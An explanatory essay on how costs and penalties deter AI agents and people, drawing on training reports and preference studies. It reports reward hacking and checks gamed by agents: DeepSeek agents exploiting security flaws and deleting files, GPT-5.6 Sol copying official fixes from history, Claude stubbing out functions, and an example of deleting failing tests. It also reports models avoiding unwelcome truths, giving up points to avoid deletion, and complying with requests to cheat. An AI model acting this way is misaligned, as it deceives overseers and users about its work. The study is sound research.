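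Before training, a model with 9 billion parameters used 8.3 calls per question on GAIA and answered 40.2% of the questions correctly. After training, it used 3.4 calls per question and answered 39.8% correctly at low effort, and used 4.4 calls and answered 43.8% correctly at high effort. A model with 27 billion parameters halved its calls at low effort, while its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. More than half of the reduction in the smaller model's calls came from attempts that had previously reached the cap of 20 calls, nearly all of which had ended in wrong answers.

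Penalizing calls deterred useful ones as well. By the researchers' count, 21% of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model stopped making at low effort had been necessary. On four other sets of questions, which mostly needed only two pieces of information, this model became less accurate at both effort levels. On one set, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. The models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters lost no significant accuracy on these questions.

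In its report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model that it released in September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) describes a price per token that depends on how much effort the user requests, on a scale from 1 to 100. For an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens at effort b, the deduction is

the smaller of C_max and k(b) × ℓ/L,

where C_max is a cap, L is a reference length, and the price k(b) falls exponentially as b rises. DeepSeek doesn't give its settings, so suppose the price is 0.8 per 10,000 tokens at an effort of 25 and shrinks by a factor of e for every 25 points. It is then about 0.29 at an effort of 50, 0.11 at 75 and 0.04 at 100. During training, the model's answers compete only with other answers to the same question at the same effort, so a long answer at 100 doesn't lose to a short one at 25.

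A model should stop reasoning when the next token adds less to its chance of being right than it costs. If that benefit shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, the exponential form makes each 25-point rise in effort add the same number of tokens to the best length. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation, since real answers need not follow the rule.

In DeepSeek's tests, raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight sets of reasoning problems from 67.1% to 76.3% and multiplied token use by about 2.5. Settings of 60 to 80 gave most of the improvement with less than half the tokens of the maximum setting.

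### How cost terms fail

Agents can reduce a penalty in several ways that their designers did not intend. The simplest is to do nothing. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, each tool call subtracts 0.1, and a hard question takes 15 calls. Answering it correctly scores −0.5, while giving up scores 0. For this reason, Ye and colleagues multiplied the value of the answer by an efficiency factor instead of subtracting a penalty, so a wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one.

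The rival method OTC-PO scores each attempt against the shortest correct attempt in the same batch, so its standard becomes stricter as the agent makes fewer calls. When Ye and colleagues used it to train the model with 27 billion parameters, the number of calls eventually fell to 0.01 per attempt. Such a collapse is hard to reverse because this kind of training works by comparing attempts, and once the agent makes no calls in any of them, the penalty is the same for all. In their own method, Ye and colleagues added an old successful solution to each batch so that the agent always had a working example for comparison, and their agents kept making calls throughout training.

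An agent can also avoid a cost by finding behavior that the cost does not cover. The soccer agent received a bonus for touching the ball, which it could collect without playing well. An agent that incurs a cost for each search could write one program that performs ten searches. It could also skip the searches and guess, which is why CARE-PO counts missing evidence as a cost.

DeepSeek's cap leaves a gap of this kind. With the same illustrative numbers and a cap of 0.5, an answer at an effort of 25 reaches the cap after 6,250 tokens, while one at an effort of 100 reaches it after about 125,000. The penalty therefore stops discouraging longer answers soonest at the effort settings where the penalty per token is highest. DeepSeek acknowledges that extra tokens add no penalty once an answer reaches the cap, but it doesn't report that its model exploited this.

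DeepSeek's agents found other ways to cheat during training. They used recently published security flaws, obtained answers from servers that supply software packages, and deleted files that their environment needed to run. DeepSeek responded partly by restricting which files and networks the agents could reach. It also counted a crash as a failed attempt and reported it to the training system. The restrictions remove options, so a higher reward can't outweigh them, although it can give an agent more reason to look for a way around them. Counting a crash as a failure deters an agent only if it has something to lose by failing.

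An agent may also pass the work to another agent whose effort is not penalized. DeepSeek trained some agents to lead teams by creating teammates and assigning them tasks. The reward included a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for delay. DeepSeek measured delay by the critical path, the longest chain of steps that had to wait for one another. Suppose the lead agent plans for 10 minutes and three teammates then work side by side for 30 minutes each. They do 100 minutes of work in total, but the critical path is 40 minutes. Ten more teammates working for the same half-hour would bring the total to 400 minutes without increasing the penalty.

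DeepSeek intended this result because it wanted agents to work in parallel. In preliminary tests with an eight-hour deadline, teams completed about 30% of attempts at a set of programming tasks, compared with about 20% for single agents. But the same penalty would do little to help a designer who wanted an agent to use less computing power overall. A penalty on only the lead agent's own tokens would be even easier to avoid, because the lead could delegate nearly all its work.

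## What deters language-model agents

Designers can reduce a language model's reward for using tokens and tool calls during training, but these penalties stop once people are using the model. Experiments are needed to tell whether costs still deter it then. A cost might change which option the model chooses or how well it performs a task, and it might also feel unpleasant to the model. Experiments can measure choices and performance, but avoiding a dull task does not show that a model feels bored.

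### Long lists and dull lists

Most studies of model preferences only ask models to state a choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models do the work they chose. Each trial showed two lists for the same task, one twice as long as the other. The model wrote A or B on the first line and then worked through that list. Three tasks were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For most tasks, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160, and each model made 900 choices.

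A model might pick short lists because it tends to keep its answers short. The researchers therefore compared tedious and creative tasks at the same length, measured in tokens. Suppose a model picks the shorter list, at about 500 tokens, 80% of the time when the task is tedious and 55% of the time when it is creative. The gap at that length is 25 percentage points. The average gap over a range of lengths is the score for what Wang and colleagues call tedium aversion.

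The models usually chose the shorter list more often when the task was tedious, and this gap was wider in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason, writing out intermediate steps before answering, the gap had a correlation of 0.83 with a standard index of capability. Among the nine that ran without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58, which was not statistically significant, and the rank correlation was only 0.28. Nine models per group are too few to tell whether the two groups differ.

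In the reasoning models, the gap widened partly because they increasingly chose the longer creative list, so a wider gap doesn't always mean a stronger aversion to tedium. The other models' gap widened mainly because they chose shorter tedious lists.

Part of the trend may also arise because weaker models' choices depend less on what the options contain. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, models chose between two professional assignments, and Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest, favoured whichever came first by odds of 257 to 1. On average, models that never reason had a much stronger position bias than the others. The researchers randomised the order, which stops this bias from creating a gap between tedious and creative tasks. But a model that chooses mostly by position will show hardly any gap, even if it would otherwise prefer one kind of task.

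The models may also have been avoiding mistakes. A model that gets 1% of conversions wrong will complete a list of 80 without error 45% of the time, but a list of 160 only 20% of the time. Metaphors don't carry this risk because they have no correct answer. In the basic rule, a longer list would then lower the chance of success without changing C, the cost. The trend with capability counts somewhat against this explanation, because better models make fewer mistakes, though they may also be better at foreseeing them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling the model that a grader will check one item at random, since the length of the list would then hardly affect the chance of passing.

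### Tokens as a measure of effort

Wang and colleagues measure a model's effort by the number of tokens it writes, including its reasoning, which they acknowledge is only the best proxy they have. The count is a reasonable guide to computation, because the network performs the same layers of arithmetic for every token, but it is a worse guide to what deters a model. If only the number of tokens mattered, writing a tedious list would deter a model no more than writing a creative list of the same length.

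For the same reason, a general penalty on tokens during training doesn't explain the gap, since it would discourage long answers of both kinds. Wang and colleagues also doubt that developers trained the aversion deliberately, because users want models to do tedious work and training often rewards them for it. People write a great deal about how dull such work is, so a model might have learned the aversion from human text. The researchers could not test this because they did not have the versions of the models from before their further training.

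Capable models don't seem to limit their activity in general. When Wang and colleagues told models they had free time, with a terminal and web access for up to ten turns, the more capable models made more tool calls (a correlation of 0.65).

Many other developers offer a reasoning-effort setting like the one DeepSeek describes. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several settings on mathematics, science questions and two sets of computer tasks, one of which consisted of repairs to real software. For the repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol completed at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest setting below the maximum. An employee who dislikes work stops when the job is done, but at high effort the model kept working on repairs it could have finished for less money. Sun and colleagues conclude that the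 setting acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget. The user pays for the extra computation, and nothing in these runs passed that cost on to the model.

Sun and colleagues also let models choose their own thinking level. The prompt warned that longer thinking costs money and takes time, and asked for the lowest level that would still solve the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. The models may have been unable to judge how hard a task was from its description, so this result doesn't show that they ignored the warning.

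### Unwelcome answers

For people, the stress of an awkward conversation can be a cost. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they had models choose which of two questions to answer. They scored features of the questions on the Elo scale, where a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Each model labelled the questions itself. The last column below converts the scores into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over a similar question at the reference level.

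| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo) | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene wording | −463 | 7% |

Unwelcome truths deterred the models more than the risk of harm did. The comparison probably understates the effect of harm, because the researchers had removed the real questions that a model judged harmful, which left mostly mild risks.

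Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy. The aversion behind it would be a practical deterrent to a useful act, like the fear that keeps people from taking a medical test. But the models always had another question to answer, so they never had to leave a user without help. They might also have avoided questions with unwelcome answers for a moral reason, such as reluctance to hurt the person asking. Researchers could give a model only such a question and check whether it answers honestly. This would show whether the aversion still matters when the model has no alternative.

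### Pain, shutdown and deletion in a points game

A researcher can also describe a cost in the prompt and vary its size. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) gave nine models a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the stated goal is to get as many points as possible. In one version, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", whose intensity the researchers set on a scale from 1 to 10. Without any mention of pain or pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time.

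Keeling and colleagues ran each pain level 50 times and fitted a logistic curve, which has the same form as the softmax rule with the pain rating as the cost. Six of the nine models picked 3 less often as the rating rose. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point of pain cut the odds of picking 3 by 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched from mostly picking 3 to mostly avoiding it once the pain passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain whatever its rating.

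Some answers seemed to depend on the wording. When Keeling and colleagues described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3, the highest-scoring option, when the pain was "excruciating". The researchers say their experiment cannot settle whether a model is sentient, but suggest that some models represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people. Those representations would be enough to produce the switching, since the pain and points existed only in the prompt.

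Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain with events that could happen to a model. In five versions, picking 3 would bring less computing power, the loss of recent capabilities, a period of shutdown, a period of human oversight or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 would earn free time. They tested eight models on each version, at eleven levels from 0 to 10, and sorted the 48 model-version pairs by how the choices changed.

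| Response to the level of the cost or reward | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large and gradual | 1 | 2.1% |
| Clear threshold | 4 | 8.3% |
| Weak or irregular | 17 | 35.4% |
| No trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

Mikaelson and colleagues count the 5 pairs in the top two rows (10.4%) as coherent. The 8.3% in their introduction covers only the threshold cases. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the categories are somewhat arbitrary, but more than half of the pairs showed no trade-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed none in any version.

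Three of the four thresholds concerned deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when there was no chance of deletion and gave them up at every level from 10% upward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them when the chance was 40% or lower and gave them up from 50% upward.

Taken literally, these choices imply a strange valuation of deletion. Picking 3 instead of 2 gains one point, so an agent for which deletion is as bad as losing D points should pick 3 only if the chance of deletion times D is less than 1. Sonnet 4.5 changed its choice between a 40% and a 50% chance of deletion, which puts D between 2 and 2.5, so deletion would be about as bad for it as losing two points in a meaningless game. A simpler explanation is that the model followed a rule of thumb, such as avoiding any option with at least a 50% chance of ending badly.

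The level of 0 is a useful check because the prompt still contains the threat but the penalty is zero. The curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers about shutdown implies that it picked 3 only about 10% of the time even when the shutdown would last no time. The word "shutdown" therefore seems to have deterred GPT-4o more than the length of the shutdown did.

A model might also avoid these events because they would stop it from earning points later. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that they were playing the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed, which counts against this explanation for that model. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers read as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and this test used 10 answers per level instead of 50, so the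 smaller sample could account for the loss of significance.

The version with free time produced only weak responses or none. But Wang and colleagues found that nearly every model strongly preferred "leisure" questions, which were designed to elicit the kind of writing models produce when free to write anything. A model can therefore favour an activity when it gets to do it, yet ignore a promise of free time in a game.

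### Anger and the price of punishment

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a game where enforcing fairness can require giving up points. One player divides 30 points between himself and another. An observer with 10 points sees the division and can give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the trial, to wipe out the divider's earnings. The study covered more than 1,000 people and four older models, GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played the observer many times under different personas.

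People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models mostly did not punish an equal division, but they punished a split of 16 to 14 nearly as readily as one of 20 to 10. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more.

This pattern looks like the persistence that Mao and colleagues proposed as a sign of moral motivation, but their test also requires a morally neutral comparison. A model that gives up nine points also loses nothing it could have used. The result may therefore show only that the models applied a rule about fairness and gave little weight to an imaginary loss.

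Liu and colleagues also had the observer rate how pleasant and how intense her feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100, before and after each decision. Reported unpleasantness correlated more strongly with punishment in three of the four models than in people. With the cost held constant, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, compared with −0.19 for people.

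In a second experiment, some observers faced the same decisions without rating their feelings. Asking for ratings increased punishment, more so in three of the models than in people, and made observers less sensitive to the cost of punishing. Reported anger thus seems to have led observers to punish and weakened the deterrent effect of the cost, though the punishment enforced a norm and was not misconduct.

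The experiment shows that asking a model about its feelings changes what it does next. It is weaker evidence that the model has an internal state that works like anger, because the model's rating becomes part of the text it continues from. A model that has just written −80 may punish only because punishing is consistent with that rating.

An emotion-like representation is a pattern of activity inside the network that tracks a concept such as fear or anger. Researchers can strengthen or weaken such a pattern without changing the prompt. They could test whether emotion deters or provokes misconduct by strengthening a pattern for fear or desperation and counting how often the model cheats when given the chance. The effect could go either way, since in people fear of an auditor deters false claims but fear of failing can motivate them. Even a clear result would not show whether the model felt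 anything, because the pattern could change its behaviour without any experience.

### Incentives and the quality of work

A preference that shapes a model's choices might not affect its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examined this with seven models. Each model first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness or saving 60 giant pandas. Zhou and Ackerman used these choices to fit a utility for each outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices, so each model's preferences were fairly consistent.

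The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, each task was a competition, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

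The researchers made the same kind of comparison for other changes to the prompt. If a change made no difference, the altered version would win 50% of the time.

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

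Promising a preferred outcome made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea to do well improved the work in 25 of them. The plea made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer on average. Promising a preferred outcome made them about 2 words longer, which could easily be due to chance.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several explanations for the null result. The models were able to write better essays, since they did so when given the plea. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in essay quality, and even essays written to save 1,000 lives were no better than those written with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either.

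In the economists' formula, effort is s/c, so a worker who gains more from the result works harder. These models ranked outcomes consistently, but their writing showed no more effort when a higher-ranked outcome was at stake. The plea worked even though it offered nothing, probably because the models treated it as an instruction. A model may therefore respond to a request for care but not to a reward for it.

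The experiment is limited as evidence about deterrence because it offered benefits to other people and animals and did not threaten the model with a penalty. A writer who thinks extra care will hardly change her chance of winning has little reason to try harder, however much she values the prize. The seven models did not include the most advanced ones, and no task gave them a chance to cheat. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

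The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt named no outcome. The drop was largest for summaries of grant proposals, which won only 30% of comparisons. The researchers had already removed outright refusals, the strongest form of resistance, so the 40.5% in the table does not include them.

A practical cost is an unlikely explanation for the drop in quality, because writing for a harmful cause takes no more effort than writing for a good one. The drop looks more like moral inhibition, or at least a trained avoidance of contributing to harm. But the judges' ratings can't show that the models held back because they took the act to be wrong. Mentioning a harmful cause could also have distracted the models or made their writing more cautious.

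### Looking up the answer

Sun and colleagues found a case where the effort setting changed an agent's conduct. They gave agents 44 repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of tasks from real software projects. The agents worked in a copy of each project. In the original version, this copy could include the project's full history, which an agent could search to find the official fix. The researchers then removed the history, blocked most of the internet, and ran the same tasks again. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were as follows.

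| | Low effort | Highest setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Read the official fix in the history | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Solved the task, original version | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Tried to look up the answer online, corrected version | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| Solved the task, corrected version | 59.1% | 59.1% |

In the original version, higher effort seemed to make the model better at repairing software. In the corrected version, the model solved 26 of the 44 tasks at both settings, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from reading the answers. The exact figures are uncertain because the model ran each task only once at each setting, but the difference in how often it looked for the answer is too large to be chance.

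One explanation is that low effort had been holding the model back. Searching a project's history takes extra commands, and a model that has learned to be brief at low effort will skip steps it can do without. Sun and colleagues note that developers who have disclosed how they train models to follow an effort setting have mostly used rewards that depend on length. If GPT-5.6 Sol learned the setting this way, then at low effort it would act as if each step were still penalized, even though the penalty applied only in training. The extra steps would deter it from searching, like the two hours needed for the expense form, and raising the effort setting would weaken that deterrent.

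The other explanation is that longer runs give the model more chances to come across the answer. On the tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was called an average of 14.7 times per task at low effort and 28.4 times at the highest setting tested. Suppose every call has the same small chance of leading to the official fix. If 14.7 calls give a 15.9% chance of finding it, then 28.4 calls give about 28%, far below 75%. Reaching 75% would take about 118 calls, eight times as many as at low effort.

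Longer runs alone therefore don't seem to be enough, though the calculation is rough. Runs may have lengthened more on the harder tasks, which the averages would not show, and the chance of a search probably varies from step to step. In one repair with reasoning turned off, the model worked out the fix in 15 calls for $0.19. At the highest setting tested, it did the same work, then searched the history, replaced its own file with the official version and confirmed that the two matched, which took 27 calls and cost $1.00. If searches tend to come after the main work, a run that stops early will rarely include one, even if the model isn't avoiding the effort of searching.

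In that example, looking up the answer added work instead of saving it. The model may have used the official fix to check its own. That would fit a broader pattern, since all eight models in the study checked more at higher effort on the corrected repairs. Among tasks from another set that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort settings compared, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Higher effort may therefore have made the model more thorough, and it may have copied the answer as a side effect.

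On balance, the figures fit better with low effort restraining the model than with longer runs merely giving it more chances, but a change in strategy could also explain them. The prompt was the same at every setting, so an instruction present only at low effort can't explain why the model avoided the official fix there. Whatever restrained the model, most of the restraint disappeared when the user raised the effort setting, which has nothing to do with right and wrong.

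Two further experiments could help decide between the explanations. The first would make the answer easy to reach at low effort, for example by listing the official fix among the files the agent sees when it starts. If the agent then read the fix about as often as it does at high effort, the work of searching had probably deterred it. The second would use long runs without high effort. Turning reasoning off sometimes produces such runs. The related model GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. If agents in these runs seldom searched for the answer, run length would not be the main cause.

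## What follows when AI systems can act cheaply

An employee who dreads the two-hour expense form can hand it to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. If giving the instruction takes her a minute and the computation costs a few cents, the form no longer deters her from claiming a false dinner. The same reasoning applies to anything that people have left undone mainly because it was too much work. It can be written as an argument:

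1. Practical costs are all that keeps some people from certain harmful acts.
2. AI agents can perform those acts at a much lower cost, to themselves and to the people who use them.
3. Nothing else replaces the lost restraint.
4. Those acts will therefore become more common.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 700 think false claims are wrong and would never file one. The other 300 have no objection, and the value they place on the money from a false dinner claim is spread evenly between $0 and $100. With the 5% chance of a $400 fine from the earlier example and the $70 burden of the old form, only the 30 who value the money at more than $90 cheat. If an agent cuts the burden to $2, the threshold falls to $22 and 234 cheat, while genuine claims also rise. The number who cheat can't rise above 300 unless the agent also weakens the other 700's scruples.

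### The cost of following someone

Privacy has long depended partly on how difficult and expensive it is to invade. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) challenges the view that the law is privacy's main protection. Physical and technological barriers also regulate what people do, and some protect privacy although nobody built them for that purpose. Surden calls these latent structural constraints.

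*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates one such barrier, the amount federal agents would have to spend to track a car for 28 days by various methods. The 28-day period comes from *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case about police who had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for that long.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
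|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $30 | $0.04 |

Covert pursuit needs five agents at $50 an hour, each driving a car that costs $5 an hour to run. The GPS figure covers four hours of agents' time to fit and remove the device and a $40 service fee. This makes pursuit 770 times as expensive. The estimates leave out equipment and data review, so they probably overstate the saving. But even if someone spent 20 hours at $50 an hour reviewing each month of movements, pursuit would still cost about 150 times as much.

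Before GPS, detectives presumably chose not to follow a minor suspect for a month because of the expense rather than out of respect for his privacy. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in *Jones*, writing that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical, because only an unusually important investigation could justify the expense of long surveillance.

The price list doesn't show how police behaviour changed. Bankston and Soltani cite a survey in which 83% of more than seventy police agencies used GPS to track suspects, but it is unclear how many of those suspects the police would otherwise have left alone. The helmet fines and the office closures are better evidence that small burdens deter people, because researchers counted what people did before and after each change.

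### A year's work in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI greatly reduced the time and labor needed for a lawful and useful project. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript. Its developers wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked in parallel and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features, and writes, "We never would've done that."

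Money may have been the smaller obstacle. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the manual translation would have cost $600,000, less than four times what the computation would cost at list prices. The time needed fell by a factor of 33. In terms of the basic rule, the agents reduced V, the value of what the team would have given up, at least as sharply as they reduced C.

Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and nobody has tested his estimate of the human labour. The $165,000 excludes his own time and the security reviews that followed. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it runs on the translated version of Bun. This suggests the translation works in practice, but it doesn't confirm the savings.

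Bun was also unusually suitable because its existing tests make more than a million checks, so the agents could discover most of their own mistakes. Without such tests, a person has to inspect the work, and the cost of acting falls less.

### The price of a completed task

Researchers disagree about whether completed tasks are getting cheaper, partly because they hold different things constant. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on standard tests by multiplying the tokens used by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

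*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers models across the market, not only the cheapest ones. The price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could not establish a trend in the price per completed task. Some estimates had it rising and others falling, and all were compatible with no change. The number of tokens each model used per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

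Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't be used to test this estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some level of performance.

These results are compatible, and which one matters depends on the act. A person who wants to file a false expense claim needs only the cheapest model that can complete the form. If using that model costs $1 today, it will cost 10 to 20 cents in a year at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found. But $1 is already so far below the $70 burden of the old form that further price cuts would hardly matter. Someone who needs the newest models, perhaps to break into a well-defended network, may face a rising price.

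Expense is also only one deterrent. Using an AI agent doesn't remove the risk of a penalty, and the agent may still skip tedious work or avoid extra steps at a low effort setting, though the user can usually raise it.

### Asking a machine to cheat

So far we have assumed that the 700 honest employees stay honest, but delegation might weaken their moral inhibitions as well as save them effort. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. Most used the private die-rolling task described earlier, with ten rolls and one cent for each dot reported.

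In the first study, with 597 participants, some people reported their own rolls and others had a machine do it. Those who delegated either wrote a rule stating what the machine should report for each roll, chose a set of examples for it to learn from, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half of those offered a machine did so. The share of honest participants was almost the same in both studies.

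| Who reported the rolls, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participant | About 95% |
| Machine, following explicit rules | About 75% |
| Machine, learning from chosen examples | About 50% |
| Machine, guided by the dial | About 15% |

Saved effort can't explain these differences, because turning the dial to profit is no easier than turning it to accuracy. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions reduce the moral cost of cheating. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and needn't think of herself as lying, much as Rabin's rule-follower avoids information that would oblige her to abstain. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to state the lie, yet honesty still fell by about 20 points with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

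The researchers then compared machines with human assistants. They asked 390 people to write instructions for both in ordinary language, and paid 975 others to carry them out. Participants asked for some dishonesty in about a quarter of the instructions, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for people. In another version, participants reported income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human assistants to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

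Human and machine assistants differed far more in how often they complied with requests for full cheating. People complied with only about 25 to 40% of these requests, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-rolling task.

Participants reported that about 15 in 100 of their instructions in the die-rolling task asked for full cheating. At the rates above, human assistants would carry out 4 to 6 of those requests and the machines about 14. If cheap machines also led twice as many people to delegate, the machines would carry out about 28. A dishonest employer who once needed a willing bookkeeper can therefore use a machine instead, which is less likely to refuse. However, the stakes in these experiments were tiny, and newer models may refuse more often.

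### What could replace the lost restraint

Developers train language models to refuse many harmful requests, which provides some of the missing restraint. Köbis and colleagues found that models were more willing to misreport a die roll than to evade a tax, and they suggest this may be because tax evasion violates a familiar norm. But the models still complied with most requests to cheat fully on the tax, so nobody can assume that this training works in every setting.

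The law can also restore a barrier to an act that has become cheap. Bankston and Soltani propose that a new surveillance technique should count as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. Under the US Constitution, the police would then generally need a warrant to use it. GPS tracking would count as a violation under this test, but a radio beeper would not, because it costs more than a third as much as covert pursuit.

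One objection is that this proposal treats efficient policing as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome efficiency but want to preserve the balance of power between the state and the individual when technology suddenly shifts it. They concede that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

In *Jones*, all nine justices found that the police had carried out a search, though they disagreed about why. Courts can thus respond when surveillance becomes cheaper, but perhaps only after it has spread. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) points to another obstacle, which is that privacy law often relies on social norms to decide what counts as a violation, and people can get used to being watched. If doorbell cameras become normal before a court considers them, the expectation of privacy that might have restrained their owners may already have faded.

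AI systems can also make it easier to enforce rules. Suppose the firm uses its own agents to check receipts against restaurant records and raises the chance of detection from 5% to 25%. The expected fine then rises from $20 to $100, so none of the 300 unscrupulous employees gains by cheating, even though filling in the form now takes almost no effort. Harmful acts therefore won't necessarily become more common just because they take less effort. An increase is more likely for harms that are hard to detect, such as secret surveillance, or that nobody has much reason to look for.

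### Charging, forbidding and training an aversion

A designer who wants to restrain an agent can charge it for an act, forbid the act, or train the agent to be averse to it.

A penalty on the act itself requires that the training process can detect the act and that the designer can estimate how much the agent might gain from it. It fails to deter the agent if the gain exceeds the penalty. A general penalty on effort is easier to apply, because tokens and steps are easy to count, but it can penalize honest work more than a shortcut.

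Suppose a programming agent earns a reward of 10 if its repair passes every test. An honest repair takes 30 steps. Deleting the failing test takes 5 steps and carries an expected penalty of 2 for being caught.

| Charge per step | Reward for the honest repair | Reward for deleting the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 7.75 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 7 |

Any charge above 0.08 per step makes cheating the better option. Claude took this sort of shortcut when Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile (convert into a form the computer can run). It replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. There is no evidence that an effort charge caused this, but such a charge would favour it, since an empty function takes fewer tokens to write. An effort charge discourages cheating when cheating takes extra steps, as searching for the official fix apparently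 did in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. The designer therefore has to know whether cheating takes more steps than doing the task properly.

A constraint applies regardless of the length of the route or the size of the gain, but the designer has to describe the forbidden act correctly and enforce the restriction. Sumner's agents at first disrupted one another with commands that hid or discarded unfinished work, so he had their instructions changed to forbid those commands. For tests that could overload the machine, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space, which those limits didn't cover, and crashed several times.

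The wording and placement of a prohibition also matter. Köbis and colleagues tested three messages on the language models: a reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting. Each message appeared either in the developer's general instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban worked best, and it was more effective at the end of the request than in the general instructions. This is inconvenient for designers, because someone has to write a separate ban for each task, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

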